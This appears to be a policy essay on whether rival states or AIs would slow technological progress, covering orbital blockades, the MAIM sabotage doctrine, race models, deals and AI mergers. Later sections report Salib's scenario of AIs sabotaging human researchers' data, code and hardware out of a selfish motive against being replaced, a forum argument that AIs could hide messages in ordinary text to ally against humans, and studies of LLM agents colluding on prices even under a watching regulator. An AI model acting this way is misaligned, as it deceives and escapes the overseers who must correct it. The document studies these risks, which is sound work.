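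A lead in launches does not by itself stop rivals from launching. The most direct way to stop them would be to hit their rockets with orbiting weapons while the engines were still burning. American planners have considered using such weapons against missiles since 1961, according to FPRI's *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* (2026), and the current Golden Dome missile defence programme calls for them again. It would need thousands of them, and according to Scientific American's *The Pentagon wants thousands of missile interceptors in orbit*, the constellation does not yet exist.

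Rivals could fight back. Parrack and Davidson discuss jamming, hacking, ground-based lasers and attacks on launch sites. FPRI's *Nuclear Weapons in Space* (2025) says that China has invested in anti-satellite weapons and that Russia is reportedly experimenting with a nuclear-armed satellite. Orbital weapons that could close off space might also shoot down a rival's nuclear missiles, so merely deploying them could upset the balance on Earth. Parrack expects the United States to build the capability but refrain from using it.

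A blockade would also have to be nearly perfect. If it had a 99% chance of stopping each launch, there would still be a 63% chance that at least one of a hundred launches got through. Rivals could attempt more launches as space industry grew. MacAskill estimates that the Sun produces enough energy in minutes or hours to send small spacecraft at close to the speed of light to every star system in the Milky Way and every other reachable galaxy. Each spacecraft could carry an AI and tiny robots able to build an industrial base on arrival.

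How long the blockade would have to last depends on how fast the spacecraft are. The blockading actor would use the time to send out its own. If these were as fast as any that came later, they would arrive first everywhere, and the blockade could end once they had enough of a head start to fortify each settlement. Slower spacecraft could lose the race even with a long head start:

| Distance | Travel time at 90% of light speed | Travel time at 99% of light speed | Head start needed to arrive first |
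|---|---|---|---|
| 100 light-years | 111 years | 101 years | 10 years |
| 2.5 million light-years (the Andromeda galaxy) | 2.78 million years | 2.53 million years | about 250,000 years |

A blockade has an even chance of lasting 250,000 years only if its chance of failing in any given year is below about one in 360,000. Keeping rivals from nearby stars therefore looks far more feasible than keeping them from distant galaxies, unless the leader's first spacecraft already travel at very nearly the speed of light.

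Once several actors had settled distant stars, they could no longer check one another's inventions. News from a settlement 100 light-years away takes a century to arrive, and any force sent in response would take at least another century to reach it, so the settlement would have more than two hundred years to finish whatever caused the alarm. If star systems are also much easier to defend than to attack, as MacAskill thinks they may be, their first owners could keep them indefinitely. The distribution of power would hardly change, while each settlement developed technology as fast as it liked.

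Finnveden and colleagues treat this outcome as an example of lock-in. If independent groups set off in different directions, a single world order could become permanently impossible. The division of the stars would depend heavily on initial conditions. The actors with the best rockets would gain most under a rule of "finders keepers", while the richest would gain most in an auction. Rivals content with a stalemate on Earth would therefore have good reason to race for the first launches, or to agree on shares before anyone left.

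Attack may be easier than defence even between stars. Parrack argues in a forum post that good governance of space might then be necessary for anyone to survive to enjoy it, since losing even one populated star system would be unbearable. Distance would make such governance very hard, because anyone who waited for proof that a remote settlement was building a weapon would get that proof a century late, perhaps only shortly before the weapon arrived.

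## Sabotage as a brake on rival AI projects

While rivals share a planet, each can sabotage the others' data centres. *Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025, starts from this fact. It was written by Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt, who used to run Google, and Wang, who founded the data company Scale AI. They expect that great powers would sabotage any rival's attempt to become the sole owner of a superintelligence, and that no government would dare to try because all of them can foresee this. They call this standoff *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction*, or MAIM, after the cold war's mutual assured destruction.

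A state might start by secretly corrupting a rival's training run, then move on to open cyberattacks, then to missile strikes on data centres or power stations, and finally to threats against targets unrelated to AI. The rival could still back down at each step.

MAIM is the closest thing in the AI literature to the idea that rivals would slow technology by checking one another. Each side in a race wants to slow only its opponent, but mutual deterrence slows both, as *Against racing to AGI* (2025), by Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, points out. The brake would be narrow, though, and probably temporary. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, aim it mainly at "intelligence recursion", meaning AI research done entirely by AI systems. They hope to hold this off for some years, until states can verify one another's restraint. Other AI work and the rest of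 technology could continue to advance in the meantime.

The nuclear comparison is loose. Nuclear powers hold back because the victim of an attack would retaliate. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) expresses this as the smallest prize that would make a nuclear first strike worthwhile:

V = (I + (1 − π)D) / π

Here π is the chance that the strike disarms the enemy, D is the damage from retaliation if it does not, and I is the loss from making the attempt. If I is 1 and D is 100, a strike with a 90% chance of success is worthwhile when the value of the prize exceeds about 12. At 50% the value must exceed 102, and at 10% it must exceed 910. In this model, a race to superintelligence lacks the deterrent of retaliation, because the winner would dominate the loser so completely that the loser could not hit back.

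Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM does not need retaliation. Rivals would disrupt the project before it was finished, as the United States has tried to do with Iran's nuclear programme, and the threat works even if nobody can tell who carried out the attack. This answers the objection, but it makes MAIM depend on rivals acting in time.

### Knowing when to strike

*Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, by Wildeford and Delaney, argues that AI development has no moment as unmistakable as a nuclear attack. A country could approach superintelligence in steps that are each too small to justify an attack. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* also lists the difficulty of observing the critical threshold among the first differences between AI and nuclear weapons.

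Moving the threshold earlier does not solve the problem. *Refining MAIM* (2025), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California, explains that a model trained to write better software will usually be better at AI research too, whether or not its developers intended this. Its abilities can also grow after training, when developers give it better tools. A ban on systems capable of automating AI research would therefore cover much of ordinary AI development. If the ban covered only using them that way, a violation would come so late that rivals might have only weeks to respond.

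Hendrycks and Khoja think rivals would have longer to act, since most projections have such research taking months or years to produce a superintelligence. They also argue that a threshold can deter without being precise. American generals have said they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons, without specifying how destructive, and no rival has taken down the country's power grid. But a vague threshold probably deters sudden acts better than gradual ones. A blackout is sudden and obvious, while the share of research that AI performs can rise slowly for years.

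A state also has to know what its rival is doing. Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that the easiest things to watch, such as chips and data centres, are unreliable guides to progress. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials with R1, a model that cost much less to develop than its American competitors. Its developers credited better algorithms, which satellite photographs don't show.

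Even accurate spying could produce many false alarms if few AI projects are real bids for dominance. Suppose five of every hundred large projects are such bids. If spies recognise 90% of the real ones and wrongly flag 5% of the others, they will raise about 4.5 correct alarms and 4.75 false ones per hundred projects. A state that attacked after every alarm would choose the wrong target slightly more than half the time.

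Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor visibility would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. That is true, although a known policy of attacking makes each mistake more harmful. They propose inspections as a remedy, which MIRI considers circular because a state would need to threaten sabotage to obtain inspections, but would need the inspections to know when to carry out the threat. The state could avoid this problem only by threatening something else, such as targets unrelated to dangerous AI.

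Developers could also hide their projects. Wildeford and Delaney mention underground data centres and training runs spread over many sites. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the largest data centres give off too much heat to be built underground easily, and that protecting a project would use time and money it needs to stay competitive. The second point is strongest in a close race. A developer with a year's lead could spare the time and money, and rivals would most want to stop that developer.

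Better protection could also make the standoff more dangerous. If secret sabotage stopped working, deterrence would rest on the threat of missile strikes, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect this to be very unstable. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* therefore suggests that supporters of MAIM should build data centres in remote places and stop short of the strictest cybersecurity, so that rivals can attack them with less risk of a wider war. This would require developers to deliberately leave their most valuable property exposed to foreign spies.

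Those spies could also steal trained models. One commenter on Wildeford and Delaney's essay counts such theft as a kind of sabotage because it narrows the gap between the two sides. Theft may well restore the balance, but it speeds up AI development overall because the thief gains a model without the victim losing it.

### Whether an attack would stop anything

MIRI mainly doubts that sabotage would do more than delay a project. Developers watch a training run closely and can go back to a saved copy if something spoils it. Destroying the hardware is harder. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only about 11% of those it could have reached. AI chips sit in many buildings with different designs and owners, and operators who noticed an attack could switch off the power.

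In two tabletop exercises about superintelligence, players representing the United States and China have often sabotaged each other's AI projects, and both sides continued at a reduced pace. David Abecassis, who wrote the MIRI essay, had not yet seen a game in which cyberattacks or even missile strikes stopped development. Such games mostly reflect what their players and designers believe, but they raise the possibility that mutual sabotage could be permanent, stable and too weak to matter much.

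How weak is a matter of arithmetic. METR reported in November 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, that AI "time horizons" are doubling about every 3.6 months. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time. Most of the tasks involve software. If that rate continued and sabotage cost every project a fixed share of its working time, progress would look like this:

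| Working time lost to sabotage | Doubling time | Growth in one year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.6 months | 10-fold |
| 25% | 4.8 months | nearly 6-fold |
| 50% | 7.2 months | about 3-fold |
| 70% | 12 months | 2-fold |

Rivals would therefore have to wreck more than two-thirds of one another's work to bring growth down to a doubling each year.

Opinion differs on how much damage sabotage could do. Michael Mazarr of the think tank RAND, one of MAIM's main critics, argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that the most advanced work is concentrated and needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, and that a powerful state could block the fragile chip supply chain for months or years. The two positions are compatible.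 Destroying a country's whole AI industry would take hundreds of strikes, but very few might be enough to interrupt its largest training run until the developer found other chips.

Delaney lists more extreme possibilities. A few nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere could damage electronics across a continent and set AI back by years. An attacker could also plant hidden instructions in a model during training, or merely claim to have done so. Making the claim takes little effort, and a government that could not disprove it might hesitate to connect the model to its weapons. The developer would still have the model, so this kind of sabotage slows the use of AI much more than its development.

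Recent tests have strengthened the case that cyberattacks could work as sabotage. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*, published on 1 December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported that the two OpenAI models took over a simulated company network without human help in every completed run. The institute had hardened the network and not deliberately planted a way in. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never succeeded.

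The conditions favoured the attackers. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than they should have had. Ruining months of training at a laboratory expecting sabotage would also be much harder than breaking into a company's network. The result is therefore weak evidence that a state could stop a rival's AI project, although it is good evidence that AI can find its way through a well-built network cheaply.

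AI-driven hacking may make a stalemate less likely. The state that is falling behind needs sabotage most, but if the best attacker is an AI system, the leader will usually have a better one. The leader can also use its own models to find and repair weaknesses before anyone else finds them. Followers might overcome this disadvantage by stealing a model or misusing one sold to the public. Otherwise, as AI does more of the hacking, sabotage will increasingly favor the leader, who could use it to hold everyone else back.

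Mazarr's objection about timing supports the same conclusion. A state that reached superintelligence before anyone attacked could use it to prevent the attack, so a fast enough leader could defeat its rivals' deterrent. Hendrycks and Khoja rely on early warning, with small acts of sabotage starting well before the danger point. But the earlier a state strikes, the less evidence it has that the project is dangerous, and waiting for more evidence makes an attack less likely to work.

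### Whether anyone would believe the threat

In a 2018 nuclear policy document, the United States said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney infer that China would risk nuclear war even by sabotaging an American AI project with software, and that it might prefer to accept the risks of American superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about bombing data centres. Delaney adds that such attacks would seem less outlandish if the two countries were already fighting over Taiwan.

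Most governments regard training an AI model as ordinary commerce and bombing a data centre as an act of war. Hendrycks and Khoja expect this to change as officials understand what superintelligence could do. They note that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. They also argue that seeking total dominance is an act of aggression, and that sabotage is therefore a form of self-defence.

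Mazarr and his RAND colleagues Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller raised a more basic problem, which Hendrycks and Khoja quote. A state that tries to build a superintelligence risks losing the project to sabotage, but a state that obeys the threat gives up the project anyway, so it might as well try.

Suppose success is worth 100 to a state and the project costs 10. Trying is worthwhile unless rivals have more than a 90% chance of stopping it. If being stopped also brought losses of 40, from sanctions or a limited war, a chance of about 64% would be enough to deter the state. The less reliable the sabotage, the more a government has to rely on threats of further punishment, including war. MIRI calls stopping the project "denial" and imposing further losses "punishment", and warns that punishment carries much more risk of escalation.

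Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful even against a state that refuses to stop. Such a state would have to spend heavily on protection, leaving less for research. It might choose less alarming methods to avoid provoking its rivals. If it ignored every warning, they would at least know what it intended. These are reasons to expect some slowing even where deterrence fails.

Delaney puts numbers on the whole argument, taking the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur:

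- There is a 70% chance that China would expect American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless.
- If so, there is a 60% chance that Chinese attacks would delay American AI by at least six months.
- If that happened, there is a 60% chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war.

Multiplying these gives about 25%, which Delaney describes as the chance that these dynamics slow AI by six months or more. His own definitions imply a 42% chance (0.7 × 0.6), because the delay already happens at the second step. The 25% is the chance that the delay happens and the United States then gives way. All three estimates are personal judgements. A six-month delay is less than two doublings at the rate METR measured.

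RAND's researchers would rather give up on sabotage altogether. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps, quickly in some fields and slowly in others, so that no single advance would justify a war. He wants the United States and China to promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and the United States to disperse and harden its data centres while keeping pace with its rivals. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, recommend making the AI industry more resilient and say explicitly that their plan is not meant to restrict the pace of progress. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) looks for ways to convince America's adversaries that a dominant United States would not abuse its power over them.

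These proposals might well be safer than MAIM, but they would also remove sabotage as a brake on progress, because rivals could no longer attack each other's data centres. On this view, a balance between AI powers is most stable when they are least able to block one another.

### Models of racing and stopping

Formal models can show when rivals would hold back, although the recent ones mostly leave out sabotage. The race-or-pause model by Roussel and colleagues, from May 2026, gives exact thresholds. It uses the gap between the two states and three other quantities. The winner's advantage, W, runs from 0, where losing is as good as winning, to 1, where the loser gets nothing. The harm from a catastrophe, C, is measured on a scale where a safe victory is worth 1. A lead counts for less when technological uncertainty, σ, is high.

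Racing is riskier than pausing but faster. If one of two equal states races while the other pauses, and σ is 0.1, the racer has an 82% chance of winning (odds of e^1.5, or about 4.5 to 1).

Roussel and colleagues give formulas for the values of C at which each state changes its mind. For two equal states, the formulas give these thresholds:

| Case | Both race if C is below | Both pause if C is above |
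|---|---|---|
| W = 1, σ = 0.1 | 1.59 | 8.86 |
| W = 1, σ = 0.2 | 0.76 | 2.16 |
| W = 0.7, σ = 0.1 | 0.81 | 5.91 |

A pause depends on trust when the harm from a catastrophe falls between the two thresholds, which in the top row are 1.59 and 8.86 times the benefit of a safe victory.

A clear lead changes the pattern. If W is 1, σ is 0.1, and one state would win 88% of the time when both make the same choice, then both race if C is below 1.35 and both pause if it is above 3.56. In between, the leader pauses and the follower races, because racing is its only real chance of catching up. Evenly matched states can therefore agree to pause over a less severe catastrophe than unequal states can, but they may also keep racing when the danger is great enough that unequal states would certainly pause.

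As a rough test of adding sabotage to this model, suppose it cut the racer's chance of beating an equal rival that pauses from 82% to 62%. The thresholds in the top row of the table would fall from 1.59 to 0.31 and from 8.86 to 0.84. Sabotage could then change behaviour by making racing less rewarding, even if it stopped no projects. This supports Hendrycks and Khoja, but it assumes that sabotage costs nothing, never leads to war, and always hits the state that is racing.

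When both states pause in this model, one of them still wins the race to superintelligence eventually, having taken the time to do it safely. Superintelligence is therefore built in both of the cases the model compares, carefully in one and recklessly in the other.

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that keep improving a technology until they decide to stop for good. Each advance by the leading firm could set off a disaster that ends both businesses. A firm continues as long as its percentage gain in profits exceeds the added risk. If another month of work carries a 2% risk, a monopolist that would gain 1% stops, while two competitors that would each gain 3%, partly by taking customers from each other, continue. In this model, development never ends earlier under competition than under a monopoly.

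Seeing one another clearly helps these firms. If each instantly sees the other stop, both stop by a definite point, because each knows that the other will follow. If they learn of a stop too slowly, or if each suspects that the other is a fanatic who will never stop, both may race until disaster strikes. At middling levels of trust, however, faster detection can tempt each firm to wait for the other to stop first, and early stopping then breaks down until detection becomes faster still.

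*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan 2026) models how long a pause can last when a leader and a follower six months behind agree to stop and monitor each other. The follower owes 81% of its initial progress to ideas that spread from the leader, so it would need 12 months to catch a leader that had stopped. But computing power doubles every six months during the pause, so after two years a cheating follower could catch up in 5.74 months. In Gan's main example, monitoring is worth its cost only while a state has at least 6.89 months to respond, and the pause can no longer hold after month 18.9. Halving the cost of monitoring would let the pause last until month 31.8, while doubling it would mean the pause could not hold at all.

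In Gan's model, states respond to cheating by restarting their own research rather than sabotaging the cheater's. Sabotage would face the same time pressure, however, because chips that accumulate during a standoff leave less time for an attack. A follower with as much computing power as the leader could catch up in only 4.4 months, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. More equal rivals are therefore harder to hold to a pause, which counts against the idea that matched powers restrain each other.

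The same model also offers some support for that idea, because a follower that gets most of its progress from the leader would slow itself down by crippling the leader. One successful attack could therefore slow both sides, at least until the follower's own research took over. But this dependence also gives the follower less reason to attack and more reason to keep copying.

RAND has also published a formal model of the race, in which states decide whether to accelerate by weighing the advantage of arriving first against the risks. Adding unreliable sabotage, hidden projects and the danger of war would bring the model much closer to what MAIM's supporters and critics are arguing about.

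### The record up to December 2026

Several AI developers are now close competitors, and they have not slowed down. According to METR, the time horizon of the best models was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026, public models had reached up to 27 hours on a newer, harder set of tasks. The heads of two leading companies have said they would prefer to go slower. Fudenberg and Koh recount that at Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor joined it. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to achieve.

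The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. Delaney thinks China's shortage of computing power could keep it from competing even if it had copies of American models. But the restrictions have not stopped Chinese developers, who have learned to do more with fewer chips. In 2025 Wildeford and Delaney estimated that China was only about six months behind the United States.

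The clearest halt so far came from a developer's own government. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, and they returned on 1 July, less than three weeks later. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) adds that OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The department acted against Anthropic through export controls, which exist to keep technology out of foreign hands, so international rivalry may have played some part. But the government used its legal power over the company to block the use of existing models, and no rival had to threaten anyone.

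This record counts against the simplest version of the claim, that having several close competitors is enough to slow technology. It is weak evidence about matched superintelligences, mainly because today's companies have little power to stop one another. OpenAI cannot lawfully sabotage Anthropic, and the courts and police would intervene if it tried. Superintelligent systems or the states behind them might face no such authority. The companies also compete mostly for customers and investment, and a firm that might lose a customer has much less reason to take risks than a state that might lose its independence.

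MAIM's supporters would not expect much sabotage yet, because they predict it when one state is about to gain an overwhelming advantage, and no state has been in that position. Some sabotage may have happened in secret, in which case METR's figures already include its effects. No one knows how fast a single developer without competitors would have progressed, so rapid progress among rivals does not show whether rivalry sped it up or slightly slowed it.

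The threshold that Hendrycks and Khoja propose may soon be tested. A rule against fully automated research would permit the acceleration that METR found at Anthropic in October 2026, and any later ones, as long as a few people remained in the process.

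## Whether the rivals would strike a deal instead

Sabotaging a rival takes a lot of resources. As in Fearon's account of war, both sides would usually prefer some division of what they are competing for. Evenly matched actors could therefore end a stalemate by agreeing on who gets what, provided each can trust the others to keep the agreement. The pace of technology would then depend on the terms, which might restrain it for decades or remove every obstacle at once.

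### What a deal is worth before anyone has won

The best time to agree may be before anyone knows who would win, according to Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026). Suppose the United States and China each have a 50% chance of gaining a decisive strategic advantage. The winner would control 10,000 units of resources and the loser 1. Each side cares about orders of magnitude, so going from 10 units to 100 is worth as much to it as going from 100 to 1,000. The value of the gamble is then the average of two logarithms:

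½ log 10,000 + ½ log 1 = log 100

Either side would accept a guaranteed 100 units instead of the gamble, and an even split would guarantee it 5,000.

The room for agreement shrinks as one side pulls ahead. The same method gives the least that each would accept:

| Leader's chance of winning | Least the leader accepts | Least the follower accepts | Left to bargain over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 100 | 9,800 |
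| 70% | 631 | 16 | 9,353 |
| 90% | 3,981 | 2.5 | 6,016 |
| 99% | 9,120 | 1.1 | 879 |

The leader would still accept an even split until its chance of winning reached about 92%. At 99%, it would insist on more than nine-tenths of everything, so a follower has good reason to make a deal early.

These figures depend heavily on how the rivals value resources. An AI that wanted as many paper clips as possible might value the last unit of resources as much as the first. An even gamble would then be worth 5,000.5 units to it, and it would have no reason to accept 5,000 unless the contest would destroy something.

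Keeping a deal is harder than finding one. An actor confident of dominating the world gains by breaking its promises, and it need not worry about sanctions or its reputation. Forethought considers several remedies. The two powers could grow in step and punish each other's small violations. This works if each can see how strong the other is, if no single violation is decisive, and if both care enough about the future. They could also sign a deal for a limited period. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 did this in effect by providing for a review after thirty years. But each power might then race to be stronger by the time they renegotiate.

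More exotic remedies rely on AI. Each side could put an AI system in charge of its retaliation, so that it would retaliate even when doing so no longer served any purpose. Or the two sides could build a joint military force run by AI systems that would enforce the treaty against both. Forethought is unsure whether any of this would work but is more hopeful than not.

Growing in step looks most like a stalemate, but it would still let both powers invent and build at great speed.

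### Merging

Two AIs might go further and merge. In a mailing list message titled *trade or merge?*, Dai (2008) compared them to two companies that want to cooperate. Companies that trade have to keep negotiating and enforcing contracts, and they miss some good deals because each hides what it knows. Merging avoids much of this, but the merged company has to stop its managers and staff from pursuing their own interests.

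Dai thought AIs could avoid that second problem by building a third AI whose goal was a weighted average of their own goals, then transferring everything they owned to it. Each would have to check the new AI only while they were building it, which he thought much easier than proving what code an existing AI is running. He suggested that any society of AIs might voluntarily merge into a singleton this way. Minds that could alter themselves but not merge might stop at two, because the last pair would have no third party to verify that both had kept the agreement.

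If two AIs merge into one that maximizes a weighted average of their goals, the weights may not match the share of resources each goal receives. Suppose two AIs want to use 100 stars for different purposes and agree on weights of 60% and 40%. If each values every tenfold increase in its stars equally, the merged AI does best by using 60 stars for the first purpose and 40 for the second. If each values every star equally, the merged AI does best by using all 100 for the first purpose, because each star adds 0.6 to the average there and 0.4 if used for the second. To get any stars in that case, the weaker AI would have to insist on a fixed share.

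A merger would end the stalemate completely, because a singleton has no rivals to block it.

Dai's later post *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost* adds a worry about AIs that people still control. An AI that lets its owners shut it down or change it could hardly merge with one that does not, so keeping an AI under control might shut it out of alliances that its competitors can join.

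### Whether AIs could read each other

Such schemes rest on the hope that an AI, unlike a government, can let others inspect how it makes decisions. Game theorists study this in *open-source games*, where each player submits a program that reads the other player's program before choosing a move. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players do better if both cooperate than if both cheat, but each does better by cheating, whatever the other does. A player can submit a program that cooperates only with an exact copy of itself and cheats everyone else. If both players submit it, they cooperate, and neither can gain by switching to a program that cheats, because the other program would detect the difference and cheat too.

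This result is much less useful for real AI systems. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) points out that the classical theory assumes each program receives its opponent's exact program. Even then, reading code is difficult. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026) describes a 2013 tournament of programs that could inspect one another, in which analysis was so fragile that the top finishers ignored their opponents' code.

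Language models can now write programs of this kind. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), they submitted Python strategies that analysed the opponent's code and adapted to it. The rules of a short Python program are visible in its code, but nobody can yet reliably read a trained AI's goals from the billions of numbers it consists of. An AI would also have to prove that it was running the model it had disclosed.

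Dai's shortcut avoids only the last problem. If the joint AI has to learn its goals through training, both makers could watch every step and still not know which goals it had learned.

### Why an AI might leave itself alone

The same difficulty could slow progress. The legal scholar Salib (2024) argues in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* that an AI able to build a more capable successor would often have good reason not to. The successor might want different things and would be better at getting them, so it would threaten the original for the same reasons that superhuman AI threatens people.

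Giving the successor the same training objective does not solve this, because an AI can learn a goal that only coincided with the objective during training. Salib describes an AI that researchers rewarded for opening locked chests in a virtual world where keys were scarce. When they moved it to a world with twice as many keys as chests, it collected all the keys before opening the last chest, because it had learned to value keys for their own sake. Similarly, an AI rewarded for producing paper clips might come to value bending metal, while a successor with the same reward might come to value casting it. The successor would then be a dangerous competitor to the first AI for metal.

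Making exact copies of itself is also unsafe for the AI if each copy's goal is to bend the metal itself. Faster hardware would be less risky, but Salib notes that the AI might have to build a chip factory to get it, which people would probably notice.

An AI's behaviour depends on the order in which it acquires three abilities: recognising this danger, improving AI, and making a successor share its goals. Salib expects AIs to acquire them in that order, because most people can understand the danger, few can improve the best AI systems, and nobody knows how to guarantee an AI's goals. He therefore predicts that progress will level off at roughly human ability until AIs learn to make their successors safe, at least if the AIs have any influence over it.

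The plateau Salib predicted has not appeared. METR attributed most of the acceleration it found at Anthropic in 2026 to AI systems doing AI research. This counts against the prediction, though not decisively, because these systems work on people's instructions and may have no lasting goals for a successor to threaten.

A rival's progress could also lead an AI to take risks it would otherwise avoid. Suppose that, if nobody else improves, staying unchanged is worth 60 to an AI, building a successor with the same goals is worth 100, and building one with different goals is worth nothing. The AI then stays unchanged if the chance of getting the successor's goals wrong is above 40%. If a rival improves, staying unchanged might be worth only 10, and a successor with the same goals might be worth 50 because it would have to share the world with the rival. The AI would then stay unchanged only if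 the chance of getting the goals wrong was above 80%.

With a 50% chance of failure, each AI would hold back as long as the other did, but both would go ahead once either did. Salib suggests that AI development may similarly have two stable outcomes, one in which everyone builds better AI and one in which nobody does. A rival's successor might also turn out hostile to everyone, which would give the other AIs a reason to block it instead of copying it.

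He thinks AIs might coordinate on restraint better than people do. There would be few of them at first, some might be copies of one another, and they might be able to show each other their code, though he concedes this may be hard. They would also have to stop people from building better AI, which they could do by corrupting researchers' data, adding bugs to their programs, damaging their hardware or producing false results that lead to dead ends. They would have a selfish motive, since people tend to stop running old models once they have better ones. In that case several AIs would slow progress, but only in AI research, and by blocking people rather than one another.

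Salib's argument undercuts Dai's. If AIs cannot make successors that share their goals, they have reason to avoid improving themselves, but they also cannot safely merge or build a joint enforcer. Once someone solves that one technical problem, they can do all three safely, and the reason for going slowly disappears.

### Whether people would have a seat at the table

Some people hope that many AIs will keep one another honest for humanity's benefit. The technologist Naam (2026), in *Plural AI*, considers concentrated power the greatest danger and wants AI to spread widely, through competing companies and models that anyone can download. He compares AI to the printing press rather than nuclear weapons, and recalls that Pope Alexander VI wanted full control of the presses in 1501. Naam would like developers "to use each other's AIs, to check each other's AIs". He expects wide access to help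 people defend their own computer systems, though he thinks break-ins will get worse in the near term. He would reconsider if he believed that one model alone could pose a material risk of human extinction.

Allison Duettmann is similarly hopeful about negotiation in *Multipolar AI is Underrated*. She imagines personal AIs that search for mutually beneficial deals, settle the terms and test in advance whether each party will keep its word. This could shrink the losses from an anticommons, where too many owners each charge a toll, because their AIs could quickly agree on one joint price. She also argues that a single organisation would test its AI for deception less thoroughly than a community of competitors would.

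Neither proposal would slow technology much. The checks Naam wants are meant to catch faults and attacks, and Duettmann's personal AIs would remove obstacles to projects that are now too hard to negotiate.

AIs could also use the same tools to make deals that leave people out. In *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans*, the forum writer Ruthenis imagines a tribe that tries to play two colonising nations off against each other. The nations hate each other much more than they hate the tribe, but they share a history and talk to each other far more often than either does to the tribe. Each nation hears about the tribe's offers, uses them as bargaining chips and makes the other a better offer. They end up dividing the territory between them.

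Superintelligent AIs might communicate with one another far better than with people. Ruthenis suggests that they could hide messages in ordinary text, inspect each other's code, or predict each other because good reasoners tend to reason alike. People would lose out even if the AIs felt no loyalty to each other, because people could not follow the negotiations or make offers quickly enough.

A commenter replies that some AIs would probably share some human values. These AIs could form a coalition with humanity, as the Allies did around democracy in the Second World War, while the AIs without such values formed a weaker coalition of necessity. The outcome then depends largely on whether any of the strongest AIs care about people. If none do, people have little to offer beyond what they already own, and the AIs may prefer to divide that among themselves. An alliance of this kind could speed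 up technological progress, since it would remove human objections to whatever its members wanted to build.

### How language models bargain today

*Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (2026) tests how well language models negotiate when one of five agents wants to prevent any deal. Each of the 40 scenarios contains a deal that would satisfy the other four. Of the six models tested, two that reason at length before answering reached agreement more than 94% of the time. Models without such reasoning often accepted deals that were worse for them than no deal, which made them look better at negotiating than they were. Agreement rates this high are possible only if the agent opposing a deal has no veto, whereas every major actor has one in a stalemate.

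*Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) tests whether six agents settle into groups that none of them would choose to leave. But the agents team up to answer questions, so their groups resemble project teams more than alliances against a dangerous rival.

Experiments on price-fixing are more relevant, because they show whether AIs can restrain themselves without a formal agreement. Firms that would all profit from high prices each have a reason to undercut the others, much as developers that would all prefer to go slower each have a reason to speed up. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) measured how far language-model agents that valued future profits raised prices above the competitive level, at which no firm could earn more in that period by changing its own price:

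| Number of agents | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| 2 | 22% |
| 3 | 36% |
| 4 | 11% |
| 5 | 3% |

With five agents, the restraint almost disappeared. It also failed when the researchers paired a language model with an older type of learning program, which could not interpret the model's attempts to cooperate. Prices in those runs stayed near the competitive level for 1,000 periods.

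*Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* (2026) found more restraint among five firms that each used GPT-4 to decide how much to produce. In all three runs, the four largest firms, which together held 95% of the market, produced less than they would have under competition, while the smallest produced more. Every firm earned at least its competitive profit. If AI powers behaved this way, the leaders would hold back while a small follower pressed ahead. That is tolerable in a market, but it could be fatal in a race where the follower might catch up.

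In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025), LLM sellers colluded more when they could send each other messages, and GPT-4.1 colluded more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Oversight could reduce collusion, but a sense of urgency could sustain it even when the agents knew a regulator was watching. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which two GPT-4 agents set prices for 300 periods, and seemingly harmless changes to their instructions substantially altered the outcome.

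Greater intelligence may not make AIs more cooperative. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* cites a 2026 benchmark in which models that reasoned better were quicker to cheat a partner they would meet only once. The benchmark also tests four remedies: repeated meetings, reputations, mediators and binding contracts. These agents all played for imaginary stakes, and many of the models are now old. Still, the price-fixing results suggest that five AI powers of different designs would probably not slow down together without an explicit deal.

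### A treaty in fiction

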